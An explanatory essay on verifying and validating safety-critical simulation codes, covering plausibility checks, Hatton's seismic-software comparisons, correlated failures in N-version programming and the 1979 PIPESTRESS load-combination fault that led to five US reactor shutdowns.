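# Validating safety-critical simulation codes beyond checks that the output looks plausible

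## What it means for a simulation code to be correct

A simulation code is a program that numerically solves a mathematical model of a physical system. Such codes predict how air flows over a wing, how a building sways in an earthquake and how hot nuclear fuel becomes when a reactor loses its cooling water. Engineers can check the predicted airflow in a wind tunnel, but some events cannot be staged, so engineers use the code's output in place of an experiment. *Verification, Validation, and Predictive Capability in Computational Engineering and Physics* (Oberkampf, Trucano and Hirsch, 2003) gives as examples the failure of a full-size reactor containment building, a fire spreading through a high-rise and a nuclear weapon in a transport accident.

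A code normally comes with a theory manual that sets out its equations, a user manual that explains its inputs, and a specification of the range over which it works. "Correct" can mean that the program does what these documents state, or that its predictions match the world. A code can solve its documented equations perfectly and still mispredict how a reactor behaves, because the equations leave something out. It can also match a measurement while solving the wrong equations, if two errors cancel by chance. The same ambiguity now affects neural networks that engineers train to replace slow codes, and programs that grade the answers of AI systems.

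### One calculation from start to finish

Take a single fuel rod, a stack of uranium oxide pellets inside a thin metal tube called the cladding. The reactor has shut down, but radioactive decay still heats the pellets, and the water around the rod is draining away. An analyst wants to know the peak cladding temperature, the highest temperature the metal reaches.

The analyst starts by replacing the rod with equations. For a long, round rod the standard one is

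ρc ∂T/∂t = (1/r) ∂/∂r (r k ∂T/∂r) + q

where T is the temperature at distance r from the centre and time t, k is the conductivity of the material, ρc is the heat that warms a unit volume by one degree, and q is the heat that decay produces in each unit volume. The left side is the rate at which a thin ring of material stores heat. The right side is the heat that flows in from its neighbours plus the heat produced on the spot. This already leaves things out. The equation ignores heat that travels along the rod, and it assumes that the rod stays round. If the cladding balloons, the model is wrong before anyone has written a line of program. Roache (1998), in *Verification of Codes and Calculations*, gives a blunter case: a user who applies a code for incompressible flow to a re-entry vehicle at twenty times the speed of sound will get nonsense, and the code is not to blame.

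A computer cannot handle a temperature that varies continuously, so a numerical method divides the radius into rings of width h and time into short steps, then replaces each derivative with differences between neighbouring values. A second derivative, for example, becomes (T₊ − 2T + T₋)/h², where T₊ and T₋ are the temperatures one ring out and one ring in. For a smooth temperature curve, the error in this formula shrinks with h², so halving the ring width cuts it to about a quarter. The power of h, here 2, is the order of accuracy. Coarse rings, long time steps and stopping an iterative solver too early all introduce error, and rounding adds a little more.

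A program solves a different equation from the one on paper if the programmer writes a plus sign where the manual has a minus, stops a loop one ring short, or converts from the wrong unit. Oberkampf and colleagues call such mistakes unacknowledged errors, and separate them from acknowledged errors such as the error of a finite grid. Theory predicts how an acknowledged error should behave as the grid gets finer, but there is no straightforward way to estimate or bound an unacknowledged one.

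The user supplies the dimensions of the rod, the decay power, the number of rings, and the coefficients for heat transfer to water and steam. Some of these values are not well known, and others will be wrong because the user mistyped them or the manual was unclear. Roache lists the instructions, the problem set-up and the interpretation of results among the places where errors enter. He attributes wrong instructions to the code's author and a wrong set-up to its user, although the author may share the blame for a wrong set-up if the manual is vague.

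The code produces a table of temperatures, and the analyst still has to read the right number from it. If the code prints a value every ten seconds, the peak may fall between two printed values. A calculation can also be good for one quantity and poor for another. The National Academies' *Overview and Study Charter* gives the example of a loaded component, where the maximum stress may be much more uncertain than the average stress, so no single statement of accuracy covers both.

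### Verification, validation and acceptance

Four terms divide up the work of finding these errors. The usage below is common in engineering, though other fields define the words differently.

| Term | Question | Yardstick | Stages it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code verification | Does the program correctly solve the equations that its documentation states? | Problems with known answers | Numerical method and program |
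| Solution verification | How large is the numerical error in this one calculation? | Finer grids, or a mathematical error estimate | Numerical method, with this user's grid and input |
| Validation | How closely do predictions match measurements, for a stated use? | Experiments | Equations and input data, seen through all the later stages |
| Acceptance | May an applicant use this code for this purpose, within these limits? | The regulator's criteria | The whole chain, including the documents |

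Roache repeats two short definitions that many engineers know by heart: verification is "solving the equations right" and validation is "solving the right equations". Neither definition covers uncertain inputs. *Uncertainty Quantification*, a Virginia Tech research group's summary of its approach, describes a separate procedure for them, which carries the input uncertainty through the calculation to see how much the output varies.

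Code verification requires an answer obtained independently of the code. Exact solutions exist only for simple cases, so engineers also manufacture solutions by choosing an answer first and then deriving a problem that it solves. The National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) does not count agreement between two codes as verification. The reference code is often unverifiable itself, and it is hard to ensure that both codes are solving the same problem.

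To see how solution verification works, suppose the fuel-rod code gives a peak of 1,120 °C on a coarse grid and 1,150 °C on a grid twice as fine. If the method is second-order, the coarse-grid error is about four times the fine-grid error, so the 30 °C difference between the results is about three times the fine-grid error. The fine-grid error is therefore about 10 °C, and the best estimate of the peak is 1,160 °C. When the analyst has run only two grids, Roache recommends multiplying the error estimate by three, which gives a band of 30 °C. The analyst has to repeat this process for each new problem, because even a verified code gives a bad answer on a grid that is too coarse. Roache complains of buyers who expect a "really good code" to relieve them of this work.

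Definitions of validation differ slightly. Oberkampf and colleagues want the word to cover only the measured disagreement between calculation and experiment, leaving others to decide whether that disagreement is tolerable. They interpret the US Department of Defense's definition as including that decision. The National Academies hold that the intended use determines the accuracy required, so a code that is off by 50 °C might be adequate for a preliminary design but useless close to a safety limit. All of them tie the result to particular conditions. Roache goes further, arguing that nobody can validate a code, only a calculation or a range of calculations.

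Acceptance is a decision about a code, informed by evidence of the other three kinds. The military term is accreditation. *Verification, Validation and Accreditation of Simulation Models* (Balci, 1997) defines it, following a Department of Defense directive, as an official certification that a model is acceptable for a specific purpose. One of Balci's fifteen principles is that a model's credibility can be claimed only for the conditions under which it was tested and accredited. Nuclear regulators have their own requirements for documents, inputs and experiments.

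### What it is worth that the output looks right

Long before any of this, an engineer does a plausibility check, judging whether the output looks right without a known correct answer. The engineer asks whether the cladding heats up when the water leaves, whether it stays below its melting point, and whether the heat that left the rod plus the heat still in it equals the heat that decay produced.

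Checking that the output looks plausible is sensible. It takes minutes and will catch a temperature below absolute zero or a rod that cools as its power rises. It is also a recognized technique in the literature. Balci sorts more than 77 techniques into four groups, from informal to formal. The informal group includes reviews, inspections, walkthroughs and face validation, in which people who know the real system judge whether the model behaves reasonably. He lists the informal techniques among the most commonly used and thinks they "can be very effective if employed properly". Balci (1998), a later textbook chapter, treats a review panel as part of a test, since its members carry out set tasks to judge the model's accuracy.

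Most of what Balci lists, though, is work on designs, documents and source text. Only face validation comes close to looking at a curve and finding it reasonable. Roache considers even careful reading of the source neither necessary nor sufficient for verification. He describes a program of about 1,800 dense lines that nobody could have checked by reading but that passed a convincing known-answer test. Checking that total mass and energy balance is a stronger test than glancing at the output, and Oberkampf and colleagues recommend it as a complement to known-answer tests. However, it does not catch an error that puts the right amount of heat into the wrong ring.

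The main trouble with checking plausibility is that a wide range of answers is reasonable. Suppose the safety limit is 1,200 °C, experience suggests a peak between 900 and 1,300 °C, and a faulty program returns 1,080 °C where the equations in its manual give 1,240 °C. Both results look plausible, but only the faulty one is below the limit. Some faults also stay hidden because of the inputs people try. Roache mentions programs that gave correct results only when certain parameters were whole numbers, because the programmers had forgotten to declare a variable as a real number. An engineer who tries 1, 2 and 5 will see nothing wrong. A numerical scheme can also be very stable and still wrong, as in the old joke Roache repeats about one that gives the same answer whatever the flow.

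Tuning makes matters worse because it can make a faulty code agree with data. Suppose a bug makes the fuel-rod code count the cooling surface twice. The analyst has measurements from a test in flowing water and can adjust one parameter, the coefficient for heat transfer to water. Halving it makes the calculated temperatures match the measured ones exactly. In the accident, the rod loses heat to steam instead of water, and the code uses an unadjusted handbook coefficient for steam. The doubled surface now carries away heat twice as easily as it should. At steady power, the calculated cladding temperature settles 400 degrees above the steam, while the real one settles 800 degrees above it. Oberkampf and colleagues warn that errors can cancel in this way and make a solution appear validated, so they put verification before validation. Tuning can still be legitimate. Structural engineers use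 it to estimate how joints deform, which theory predicts badly, and Roache thinks the term deserves its bad name only when every new set of data needs a new adjustment.

Engineers judge whether a temperature is reasonable from experiments, plants in normal operation and earlier runs of similar codes. Safety analysis deals with conditions outside that experience. Oberkampf and colleagues name the assessment of reactors during failure as a case where the conditions of interest can be far from the tested ones, and where lack of knowledge about the physics dominates the uncertainty. If two processes have never been observed together in an experiment, nobody has a well-founded idea of how they behave together, though an expert may still have a confident one, quite possibly from the output of another code. It is also hard to tell when a calculation has moved outside familiar conditions. The National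 Academies point out that a problem with very many parameters has so many possible combinations that virtually any new case is an extrapolation.

### How much a pass should change one's mind

A small calculation shows what a plausibility check is worth as evidence. The numbers are illustrative. Suppose that 30% of codes have a serious fault, that 80% of the faulty codes still produce output that looks right, and that 99% of the sound ones do. Out of 1,000 codes, 300 are faulty and 240 of those pass. Of the 700 sound codes, 693 pass. The chance that a code which passes is faulty is then

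240 / (240 + 693) ≈ 0.26

or about 26%. Before the check it was 30%, so the pass has bought four percentage points. A failure is far more informative. Of the 67 codes that fail, 60 are faulty, which is about 90%. The check is a good reason to reject a code and a poor reason to trust one.

If a second expert judged the output fully independently, the 26% would fall only to about 22%. But two engineers with the same training who look at the same curve will tend to miss the same faults, in which case the figure would barely change. A large reduction requires a test that faulty codes rarely pass. If only 5% of faulty codes passed, along with 99% of sound ones, 15 of the 708 codes that passed would be faulty, or about 2%.

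The inputs are debatable. If only 5% of codes were faulty to begin with, about 4% of those that passed the plausibility check would be faulty, and a user might accept that. But the rate would be low almost entirely because few codes were faulty to begin with, since the check would reduce it by only about one percentage point.

### Whether anyone can verify a model

In a well-known paper, *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argued that no test, however good, can verify or validate a numerical model of a natural system. They wrote in the context of the proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, and took their examples from groundwater and geochemistry.

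In their view, verifying a statement means demonstrating its truth, which is possible only in a closed system, one whose components are all established independently and known to be correct. Mathematical proofs are closed in this sense, but a groundwater model is open because it depends on the conductivity of rock that nobody has drilled, averages over pores too small to represent, and uses measurements that contain assumptions of their own. When the model's prediction fails, it is often hard to tell whether the theory or one of these auxiliary assumptions is at fault.

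Oreskes and colleagues think a modeller learns less from a successful prediction than from a failed one. "If the model is right, the water table will drop two metres; it dropped two metres; so the model is right" commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent, since a different model could have predicted the same drop. Errors in two assumptions may also cancel, often without anyone being able to know. Hydrologists sometimes tune a model on half of their data and "verify" it on the other half. Oreskes and colleagues reply that the model nearly always needs more tuning to fit the second half, so this "verification" is really part of the tuning. They call the outcome "forced empirical adequacy". They cite a review of five cases in which hydrologists compared earlier predictions with what had happened, and none of the models had predicted accurately. A model can still be confirmed, but only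 by degrees and never completely. They suspect that the same holds for many models in biology, economics and artificial intelligence.

Engineers objected to this. Roache dismissed it as "worthless semantics and effete philosophizing" by people with no feel for error tolerance or range of application. His underlying argument is that "verify" and "validate" are technical terms, so their everyday meanings do not show what engineers claim when they use them. Verification is a mathematical claim about equations, and validation is a claim about agreement with experiment, within a tolerance and for a stated use. Neither means that the model is true. Oberkampf and colleagues also disclaim "absolute truth" and ask only for a statistically meaningful comparison with measurements.

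The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Oreskes and colleagues concede that the closed mathematical parts of a model, like an algorithm, may be verifiable, and they call comparison with exact solutions a critical step in developing a code. Much of their criticism is aimed at official definitions from the 1980s, such as one from the US Department of Energy under which validation shows that a code "indeed reflects the behavior of the real world". Oberkampf and colleagues adopt a much more modest definition, based on the degree of accuracy from the perspective of the intended use. So the reply seems right on the narrower question of whether a program solves its documented equations.

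Babuška and Oden (2006), in *The Reliability of Computer Predictions*, hold that verification can reach a high degree of confidence and that validation is the major bottleneck for prediction. Ecologists have also disagreed about validation. Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, found that some authors considered it essential and others considered it impossible. One objection by Oreskes and colleagues applies even to the mathematics. A match with an exact solution covers only the range of that solution, and people build codes to go beyond that range.

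Engineers disagree about what it means for a simulation code to be correct. Roache argues that code verification can and should be finished, like a mathematical proof. Oberkampf and colleagues doubt that anyone will ever prove a complex code correct. They compare verification to building a legal case, in which evidence accumulates that the code has no apparent errors. They report that, on Roache's view, verification applies only to a fixed version of the code, any change means verifying again, and nobody may call the entire code verified until tests have exercised every line and all plausible combinations of options that affect one another.

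## Nine seismic programs that gave nine convincing and different answers

How far a plausible result can be trusted depends on how many codes have faults and how much those faults change the answer. Les Hatton, a software researcher at the British company Programming Research, tried to measure both between 1990 and 1994. *The T-Experiments* (Hatton, 1997) describes his two studies, which he pictured as the strokes of a letter T. For the crossbar, T1, he surveyed source code from many industries, and for the stem, T2, he ran software from just one, seismic data processing for oil and gas exploration.

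### The same data through nine packages

A survey ship sends sound into the seabed and records the echoes, which are rarely stronger than the noise around them. Software then applies about 30 mathematical operations, each to the output of the one before, to produce a picture of the rock layers. Rival companies wrote this software secretly, but much of it implemented the same published algorithms. The industry had therefore produced independent versions of one program, which are usually too expensive to commission deliberately.

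Hatton and Andy Roberts, of Enterprise Oil, compared nine of these packages. Each had about 750,000 lines of Fortran, of which the experiment exercised perhaps 150,000. Every package received the same input data. A 46-page document fixed the order of the operations and the value of every parameter that a user could set, and Hatton and Roberts checked that the companies had followed it. The main sequence consisted of 14 published algorithms, and they compared the data after each one. They put another 20 algorithms, whose details varied between companies, on side branches.

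At the first comparison point, after each package had read the tape and converted the numbers to its own machine's format, the results agreed to within about 0.001%, or roughly six significant figures, the limit of the arithmetic. By the fourth point the spread was around 8%. Between the sixth and the tenth, where the heavy computation takes place, it rose to between 30 and 100%. A data compression step reduced it to about 20%, but it returned to around 100% by the fourteenth point, where a geoscientist begins to interpret the picture. By then the packages agreed to about one significant figure. Rounded to one significant figure, cladding temperatures of 1,080 °C and 1,240 °C are both 1,000 °C, though only the first would be below a safety limit of 1,200 °C.

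These percentages are average absolute differences between the packages, with gross outliers trimmed. Hatton found that differences became obvious to the eye at about 5%. The percentages exclude shifts of one or two time steps, which Hatton removed from many of the recordings before calculating the differences. Such shifts usually mean that a program starts counting one place too early or too late. In their 1994 paper on the experiment, *How Accurate Is Scientific Software*, Hatton and Roberts estimated that disagreement grew by about 1% for every 4,000 lines of code. Because the spread rose in jumps and once fell, that rate indicates the rough scale of the problem but does not predict the error of any other code.

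The disagreement was also nonrandom. It tended to follow the structure of the underlying data, and the results fell into distinct groups with a few outliers. No single package was to blame, because although one was poor throughout, at times others were furthest from the rest. Wilson (2021), in a research review titled *How Reliable is Scientific Software*, takes "nonrandom" to mean that the developers of different packages made similar mistakes. Hatton does not go that far. The grouping would fit shared mistakes, but different mistakes can also produce errors that follow the data. Either way, a geologist may recognise random scatter as noise but could mistake an error shaped like a rock layer for a real layer.

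The nine final pictures showed the same stretch of a North Sea gas field. According to Hatton, they supported different but equally legitimate readings of the rock, and experienced geoscientists from companies outside the study confirmed this. The differences were large enough to put a 20-million-dollar well in the wrong place. Writing almost twenty years after the experiment, in *Defects, Scientific Computation and the Scientific Method*, Hatton adds that positioning a well reliably in this kind of field requires accuracy to three significant figures. The geoscientists had therefore accepted nine pictures that could not all be accurate enough to position a well. Even drilling would not have settled which picture was best, because it disturbs the rock.

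### Why Hatton blames the software

In an earlier study, Hatton and other colleagues had run one seismic package on several machines with the same data, and its results agreed to four figures, even though different computers and compilers round numbers differently and a long calculation can magnify the effect. Hatton also used two independently written versions of the program that made the comparisons, in case one was wrong. The near-perfect agreement at the first comparison point suggested that both worked, and they picked up two subtle errors in the packages that the developers later confirmed. Vague specifications added to the disagreement, since the spread on the side branches was two to seven times as wide as on the main sequence. But even the main sequence, which used published mathematics, ended with only one figure of agreement.

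The most direct evidence came from feedback to the developers. Several times, for different packages, Hatton and Roberts reported an obvious discrepancy, and each time the developers found a fault and removed the discrepancy by correcting it. Some of these faults had gone unnoticed through many years of running time, even though every company had a quality system and a written testing policy. Each correction brought the packages' results closer together. Hatton points out that nobody can say what the results were converging on, because the true structure of the rock under the seabed is unknown.

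Hatton calls the evidence for software problems overwhelming. It is overwhelming evidence that well-tested packages in daily use contained faults large enough to matter, but weaker evidence that faults explain all of the disagreement. The feedback covered only a few discrepancies, and a published formula can leave choices open, such as what to do at the end of a recording, which two competent programmers will settle differently. But an undocumented choice can do as much damage as a mistake to a user who relies on the manual.

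Even within a single package, results from before and after routine improvements agreed to only one or two significant figures. This is a good argument for Roache's rule that verification applies to one fixed version of a code.

### Faults that show without running the code

For T1, Hatton ran static analysers, programs that search source code for misuse of the language without running it, on about 3.3 million lines of Fortran and 1.9 million lines of C. Typical faults include reading a variable before it has been given a value and calling a subroutine with the wrong arguments. The code came from 123 packages in dozens of application areas, including nuclear engineering and medical systems, and all the packages were in regular use.

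On average, one call in 7 in Fortran did not match the subroutine it called, compared with one in 37 in C. Hatton's summary gives about 12 serious faults per 1,000 executable lines of Fortran and 8 per 1,000 of C, but his figures are not quite consistent. Another count in the same paper gives about 5 per 1,000 for C, and *The Quality And Reliability Of Scientific Software* (Hatton, 1993) reported a detectable fault every 80 lines in C and every 130 in Fortran, which makes C the language with the higher fault rate. The overall rate of roughly one fault per hundred lines seems more trustworthy than the comparison between languages.

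The fault rate did not depend on the industry, how critical the software was, or whether a quality system was in place. The worst package, which Hatton described as "a very expensive random number generator", came from nuclear engineering. It had 140 faults per 1,000 lines, weighted by how likely each was to cause a failure.

A fault in the code may never affect a result. Hatton cites Adams's analysis of IBM products, in which about a third of the faults took more than 5,000 years of running time to cause their first failure. He says he does not know how closely the T1 fault rates correspond to the T2 disagreements. He links them indirectly, arguing that because seismic software did better than average in T1, it would be surprising if only seismic software gave inconsistent results.

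### How far the findings carry to present software

Looking back, Hatton thought the lessons of T2 were probably still just as valid, because companies used the same language, much of the same software and the same test methods, and "software engineers haven't changed". This is his opinion, as he did not repeat the measurement.

Malik and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2019, which Wilson's review covers. They gave the same sonar recordings to the developers of five programs that map the seafloor from the strength of its echoes. Finished maps from such programs can differ by more than 5 decibels, a factor of about three in intensity, so they asked for intermediate results to find where the differences began. They found large differences straight after the programs had read the raw data, the stage at which Hatton's packages still agreed almost perfectly. Their diagnosis also differed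 from Hatton's. They traced some of the differences to different scientific assumptions and others to different ways of calculating.

The kinds of fault that T1 counted also still occur. *ASCEND* (2026), which describes AI agents that carry out scientific computing, includes an attempt to make a released solver run in parallel. The parallel version had to match the original bit for bit, but small differences appeared that at first looked like rounding. Investigating them revealed that the original wrote past the end of an array and read a variable before it had a value. The second fault visibly changed the results, and a static analyser flags it directly.

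One solver cannot show how common such faults are now. Hatton calculated that 24% of the serious faults in C would disappear if programmers always declared what arguments a function takes. Modern compilers catch many of these omissions, so applying his rates per 1,000 lines to code written today would be a mistake. The geoscientists' behavior is less tied to its period, because they had no known answer to compare the pictures with, and better compilers do not provide one.

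### What agreement between codes is worth

Hatton recommends checking any announced result with at least one independent implementation, and such comparisons do find faults that other tests miss. In 1979 a disagreement between two codes for reactor piping exposed a fault in one of them. *Truecell reproduces R Seurat's single-cell analysis outputs natively in the Python ecosystem* (2026) describes a Python rewrite of Seurat, a widely used package for analysing data from individual cells. Eleven of the 18 comparisons with Seurat uncovered defects in the rewrite that its own tests had missed.

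A mismatch between two codes does not show which one is wrong. The Truecell developers kept one difference from Seurat because they concluded that copying Seurat would make their program disagree with the data. A mismatch proves an error only if both codes were supposed to answer the same question. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026), a case study of software that processes satellite catalogues, mentions two catalogues that end the record of the same mission differently. One ends it when the spacecraft docks and the other when it lands, and both are correct.

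Agreement is harder to interpret. It would be strong evidence if independently written programs failed independently, which John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested in 1986. Twenty-seven students at two universities, without communicating, each wrote a program from the same specification to decide from radar points whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran the versions on a million random inputs and compared their output with that of a reference program. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a commentary on the experiment, two or more versions failed on the same input 1,255 times, compared with about 127 expected if failures had been independent.

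Eckhardt and Lee had published an explanation the year before: some inputs are hard for everyone. Let θ be the fraction of all the programs people might write that fail on a given input. The chance that two separately written programs both fail on a random input is the average of θ² over all inputs, and

average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

If programs failed independently, the joint failure rate would equal only the first term on the right. Suppose that one input in 1,000 makes a fifth of all programs fail and the other inputs cause no failures. The average of θ is then 0.0002, so under independence two programs would fail together once in 25 million inputs. The true rate is one in 25,000, a thousand times higher. This is a problem for safety analysis because two codes are most likely to fail together on the hard problems, where an analyst most wants a second opinion.

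The students' programs were small and made logical decisions, so the factor of ten does not apply to reactor codes. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) found the same effect in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, when they gave the same specification to AI coding agents, using 23 language models and three programming languages. Of 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, against 115 expected. A few recurring faults caused most of these joint failures, and they appeared across languages and vendors. Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

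They also measured how much voting among programs reduces failures. A single program failed 387 times on average. When three programs voted and the majority decided, the average fell to 131, and about two-thirds of the possible trios never failed. That is a real gain, but three programs that failed independently at the same rate would have outvoted the right answer less than once in a million inputs. Hatton similarly accepts that failures are correlated, but he thinks programs remain independent enough that comparing them can expose defects other tests have missed.

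Simulation codes may share much more than a specification. Two reactor codes can use the same published formula for heat transfer, the same tables of steam properties and the same experiments for tuning. Comparing their results then cannot reveal errors in any of these. In an extreme case from the satellite study, two supposedly independent checks imported the same incorrect list of constants, so no input could have made them disagree about it. Someone found the errors on a second pass through the data, made only because the results seemed thin. Reading the documentation of the data fields, instead of guessing their meaning from the values, helped expose them.

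In a 2003 report for Sandia National Laboratories, *On the Role of Code Comparisons in Verification and Validation*, Timothy Trucano, Martin Pilch and William Oberkampf call the use of code comparisons for validation improper and dangerous. They accept that comparisons may help somewhat with code verification, but they want developers to do better verification work first.

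## The piping code that closed five reactors in 1979

In March 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered five reactors to shut down, or to stay shut, after two codes had given different stresses for the same pipes. Stone & Webster, an engineering company that had analysed piping for all five, had used the older code, PIPESTRESS, to check that safety systems would survive an earthquake. In one step, PIPESTRESS let large loads cancel out on paper.

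### How the code added up an earthquake

Supports and snubbers hold a reactor's pipes in place. A snubber lets a pipe move slowly as it warms up but holds it still during a sudden jolt. To size the supports and snubbers, engineers need to know the load that an earthquake would put on each one.

A shaken pipe vibrates in several patterns, called modes, each at its own frequency. Calculating this motion second by second is laborious, so engineers often use a response spectrum, a curve that gives the largest response the design earthquake would cause at each frequency. The curve gives the size of each peak response, but not when it occurs or which way the pipe is moving at that moment.

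An earthquake moves the ground vertically and in two horizontal directions at once. The code calculates the response to each direction separately, then combines the results. In a pipe with bends, both north–south and vertical shaking can push a support up or down. Suppose that at one support, north–south shaking produces a vertical load of +10 and vertical shaking produces −8. There are three common ways to combine these loads.

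| Method | Combined load | Assumption about the two loads |
|---|---|---|
| Signed (algebraic) addition | 10 − 8 = 2 | They peak together, in opposite directions |
| Square root of the sum of squares | √(10² + 8²) ≈ 12.8 | They vary independently |
| Absolute addition | 10 + 8 = 18 | They peak together, in the same direction |

SHOCK 2, the PIPESTRESS subroutine that did this step, used signed addition. The NRC told plant owners in *Information Notice No. 79-06, Stress Analysis of Safety-Related Piping* (1979) that they should combine such loads by one of the other two methods.

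All three are special cases of one formula. If two loads fluctuate like random noise, with peaks of size a and b and a correlation ρ between them, the peak of their sum is roughly

√(a² + b² + 2ρab)

With a = 10 and b = 8, a correlation of −1 gives 2, zero gives 12.8 and +1 gives 18. Signed addition gives 2 in this example, which assumes that the two loads oppose each other perfectly throughout the earthquake. A response spectrum gives no basis for that assumption. Signed addition is valid in a time-history analysis, which follows the shaking moment by moment, because each load then has a real sign at each instant.

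The fault was hard to see in the output. A support built for a load of 5 appears adequate at a calculated load of 2, but the 12.8 given by the square-root method would overload it. When the two signs agree, signed addition gives 18, which is higher than the square-root result. The output would therefore contain some loads that were too high and others that were too low, and an engineer reading it could not tell which was which. The NRC also pointed out that the difference matters only in pipe runs where horizontal shaking causes vertical loads and vertical shaking causes horizontal ones. A test of the code on a simple straight pipe would have shown nothing wrong.

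### From a valve's weight to five shutdown orders

Beaver Valley Unit 1 in Pennsylvania was the first of the five plants to come under suspicion. In 1978 Stone & Webster was modifying the plant's safety injection system, which pumps water into the reactor in an emergency, and modeled some of the pipes in NUPIPE, a newer code. Then a supplier reported that its valves were heavier than its drawings showed. The extra weight did not affect the piping design, but while checking this the engineers found stresses above the limit at several anchors. The NRC (1979) gave Congress a chronology of what followed.

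Duquesne Light, the plant's licensee, reported the problem on 26 October 1978 and blamed errors in the original hand calculations. Two weeks later it said the report was erroneous because later computer calculations had found the pipes acceptable. Those calculations used PIPESTRESS, so for a while the faulty code's results were taken as evidence that there was no problem.

In its full report of 6 December, Duquesne Light mentioned that the two codes summed forces differently. It described NUPIPE's technique as more conservative and defended the older technique as accepted practice for plants of Beaver Valley's generation. The NRC did not ask for the newer technique until December 1974, in Regulatory Guide 1.92, and then only for plants that entered licensing after April 1975, but a plant's licensing date does not affect whether loads from different directions cancel.

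In early November an NRC inspector asked what assurance there was that the error was limited to these few points, this system and this plant. Four phone calls to the site followed in six days. In January the inspector's regional office asked headquarters to reconcile the two sets of results, and the request took weeks to pass between departments. On 1 March NRC staff asked to see a computer run. Stone & Webster had a policy against handing over such proprietary data, so the company brought a run to a meeting on 8 March.

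The NRC staff went into that meeting believing that both codes were acceptable and that a modelling or input error explained the difference. This was a reasonable guess, since Duquesne Light had already said that the two models distributed the pipe's mass differently and gave the supports different stiffness. The sample run showed that the difference came from signed addition instead.

Beaver Valley stopped producing power on 9 March. Stone & Webster identified four other reactors with the same problem: FitzPatrick in New York, Maine Yankee, and Surry 1 and 2 in Virginia. New calculations over the weekend showed overloaded supports and then overstressed pipes at Beaver Valley. On 13 March the NRC ordered the plants to go into cold shutdown within 48 hours and stay there until their owners had reanalysed the piping and made any repairs. Denton (1979), the NRC's director of reactor regulation,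 wrote in the orders for Surry that one reason was the plant's use of the same revision of the same code. Surry 2 was already shut for repairs to its steam generators.

Nobody had set out to test PIPESTRESS. Stone & Webster ran those pipes through a second code only because the plant needed a modification and the valve drawings were wrong.

### A wrong program or a wrong method

Devanney, a blogger who criticises nuclear regulation, calls the fault a bug. That word covers two different faults, and different tests find them.

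Suppose a manual specifies that the code combines loads by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, but the programmer has written a plain sum. A test with loads of +10 and −8 exposes the error, because the code returns 2 and the manual's formula gives 12.8. Now suppose the manual specifies signed addition instead. The code still returns 2, which now matches the manual, so it passes code verification. To find this fault, someone has to ask whether signed addition is the right method for an earthquake.

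Most of the evidence suggests that the error in PIPESTRESS was a wrong method rather than a programming mistake. According to the NRC's *Order to Show Cause* for Beaver Valley, the code named in the plant's licence application used signed addition, and the treatment "was not recognized" as incorrect at the time. Duquesne Light had defended the technique as an accepted one, which it would be unlikely to do for a programming mistake. The NRC conceded in its *Responses to Questions in June 26, 1979 Letter from Senator Gary Hart* that it had no specific guidance when it first reviewed these plants. Some design companies had used signed addition, some had used the square-root method and others had added absolute values.

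A second code, ADLPIPE, had the same fault, which came from a method that was correct for its original purpose. The consulting firm Arthur D. Little developed the code in the late 1960s, and its developer, I. W. Dingwell, explained its history in a memorandum that the NRC attached to its answers. He had wanted to model an earthquake that strikes a building at an angle to the axes of the calculation. The program splits that single motion into components along the axes. These rise and fall together, so adding their effects with signs is correct. Some users, however, entered three separate directions of shaking in a single run. The program added those effects with signs too, so within one mode they could cancel to zero.

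The firm had published the method in 1969 and checked the program against hand calculations, published solutions and an experiment. One check used an example by D. Young, whose formulas cover shaking in only one direction, so it could not test how the program combined three directions. Dingwell thought the error's effect was limited because the program then combined the modes by the square-root method. He estimated the difference in the final result at about 33%.

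A wrong method is the best explanation of the evidence, but it remains an inference, and one earlier review points against it. A few years before, the Reactor Safety Study, a federal estimate of accident risk that used Surry as one of its model plants, had examined this same step. The study team judged the method of combining forces incorrect but harmless, because they understood that the code added absolute values, which would overstate the loads. These specialists misread what the program did, either because the documents were unclear or because they relied on something else. The NRC's notice and orders do not quote the manual for SHOCK 2, and correspondence from the NRC (1979) shows that Stone & Webster asked to keep material on the subroutine confidential.

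It also explains why a second code exposed the error when a known-answer test might have missed it. NUPIPE combined the loads by a different method. If Stone & Webster had chosen another code that added the loads with their signs, the two codes would probably have agreed despite the error, which is the usual weakness of comparing codes.

### What the NRC asked of every other plant

On 14 April 1979, the NRC issued *Bulletin 79-07*, which contained four requests for every power reactor with an operating licence or a construction permit. Operating plants had ten days to reply. The NRC asked in item 1 whether any code used for safety piping had added loads with their signs, and in item 2 for the program listings of any that had. In item 4, it asked for a plan to re-evaluate the affected pipes and an estimate of how well the plant would withstand an earthquake in the meantime.

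Item 3 required owners to verify that every piping code had been checked against benchmark problems or compared with other piping codes. They also had to name the problems or codes, or else describe in detail how they knew that each program "gave results which corresponded to the correct performance of their intended methodology". This is close to a definition of code verification, which finds errors in a program but not in the method it implements. PIPESTRESS could probably have met the requirement, since adding with signs seems to have been its intended methodology, and the NRC needed item 1 to find that kind of error.

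About two dozen plants turned out to have used some form of signed addition, half of them extensively. A table the NRC compiled in October lists 25 operating reactors, including the original five, and four under construction. Several had used the method for only a few piping lines, and others for the main loop that carries water through the reactor.

The NRC already had a programme that might have caught the fault. In 1973 its predecessor's staff noticed that applicants were using more and more stress codes, and that someone would have to examine each one. They proposed a set of standard problems with reference answers, which Brookhaven National Laboratory produced using SAP-IV, a structural code from the University of California at Berkeley. Brookhaven published the first five problems in December 1977, ranging from a simple structure under a steady load to an earthquake acting on a complete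 two-loop reactor system, including its vessel, steam generators and pumps.

A regulator's benchmark problem can detect that a code uses an unaccepted method, which a test derived from the code's own manual cannot do. The reference answer is calculated with the method the regulator accepts, so a code that uses a different method fails even if it implements its own method perfectly. This works only if the problem includes bends and shaking in more than one direction, and the reference code is itself correct.

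But the programme targeted new applications. When the NRC issued Regulatory Guide 1.92 in 1974, the staff did not check whether older plants had used methods that the guide ruled out. The regulator had therefore known for more than four years which method was right without knowing which running reactors had used another.

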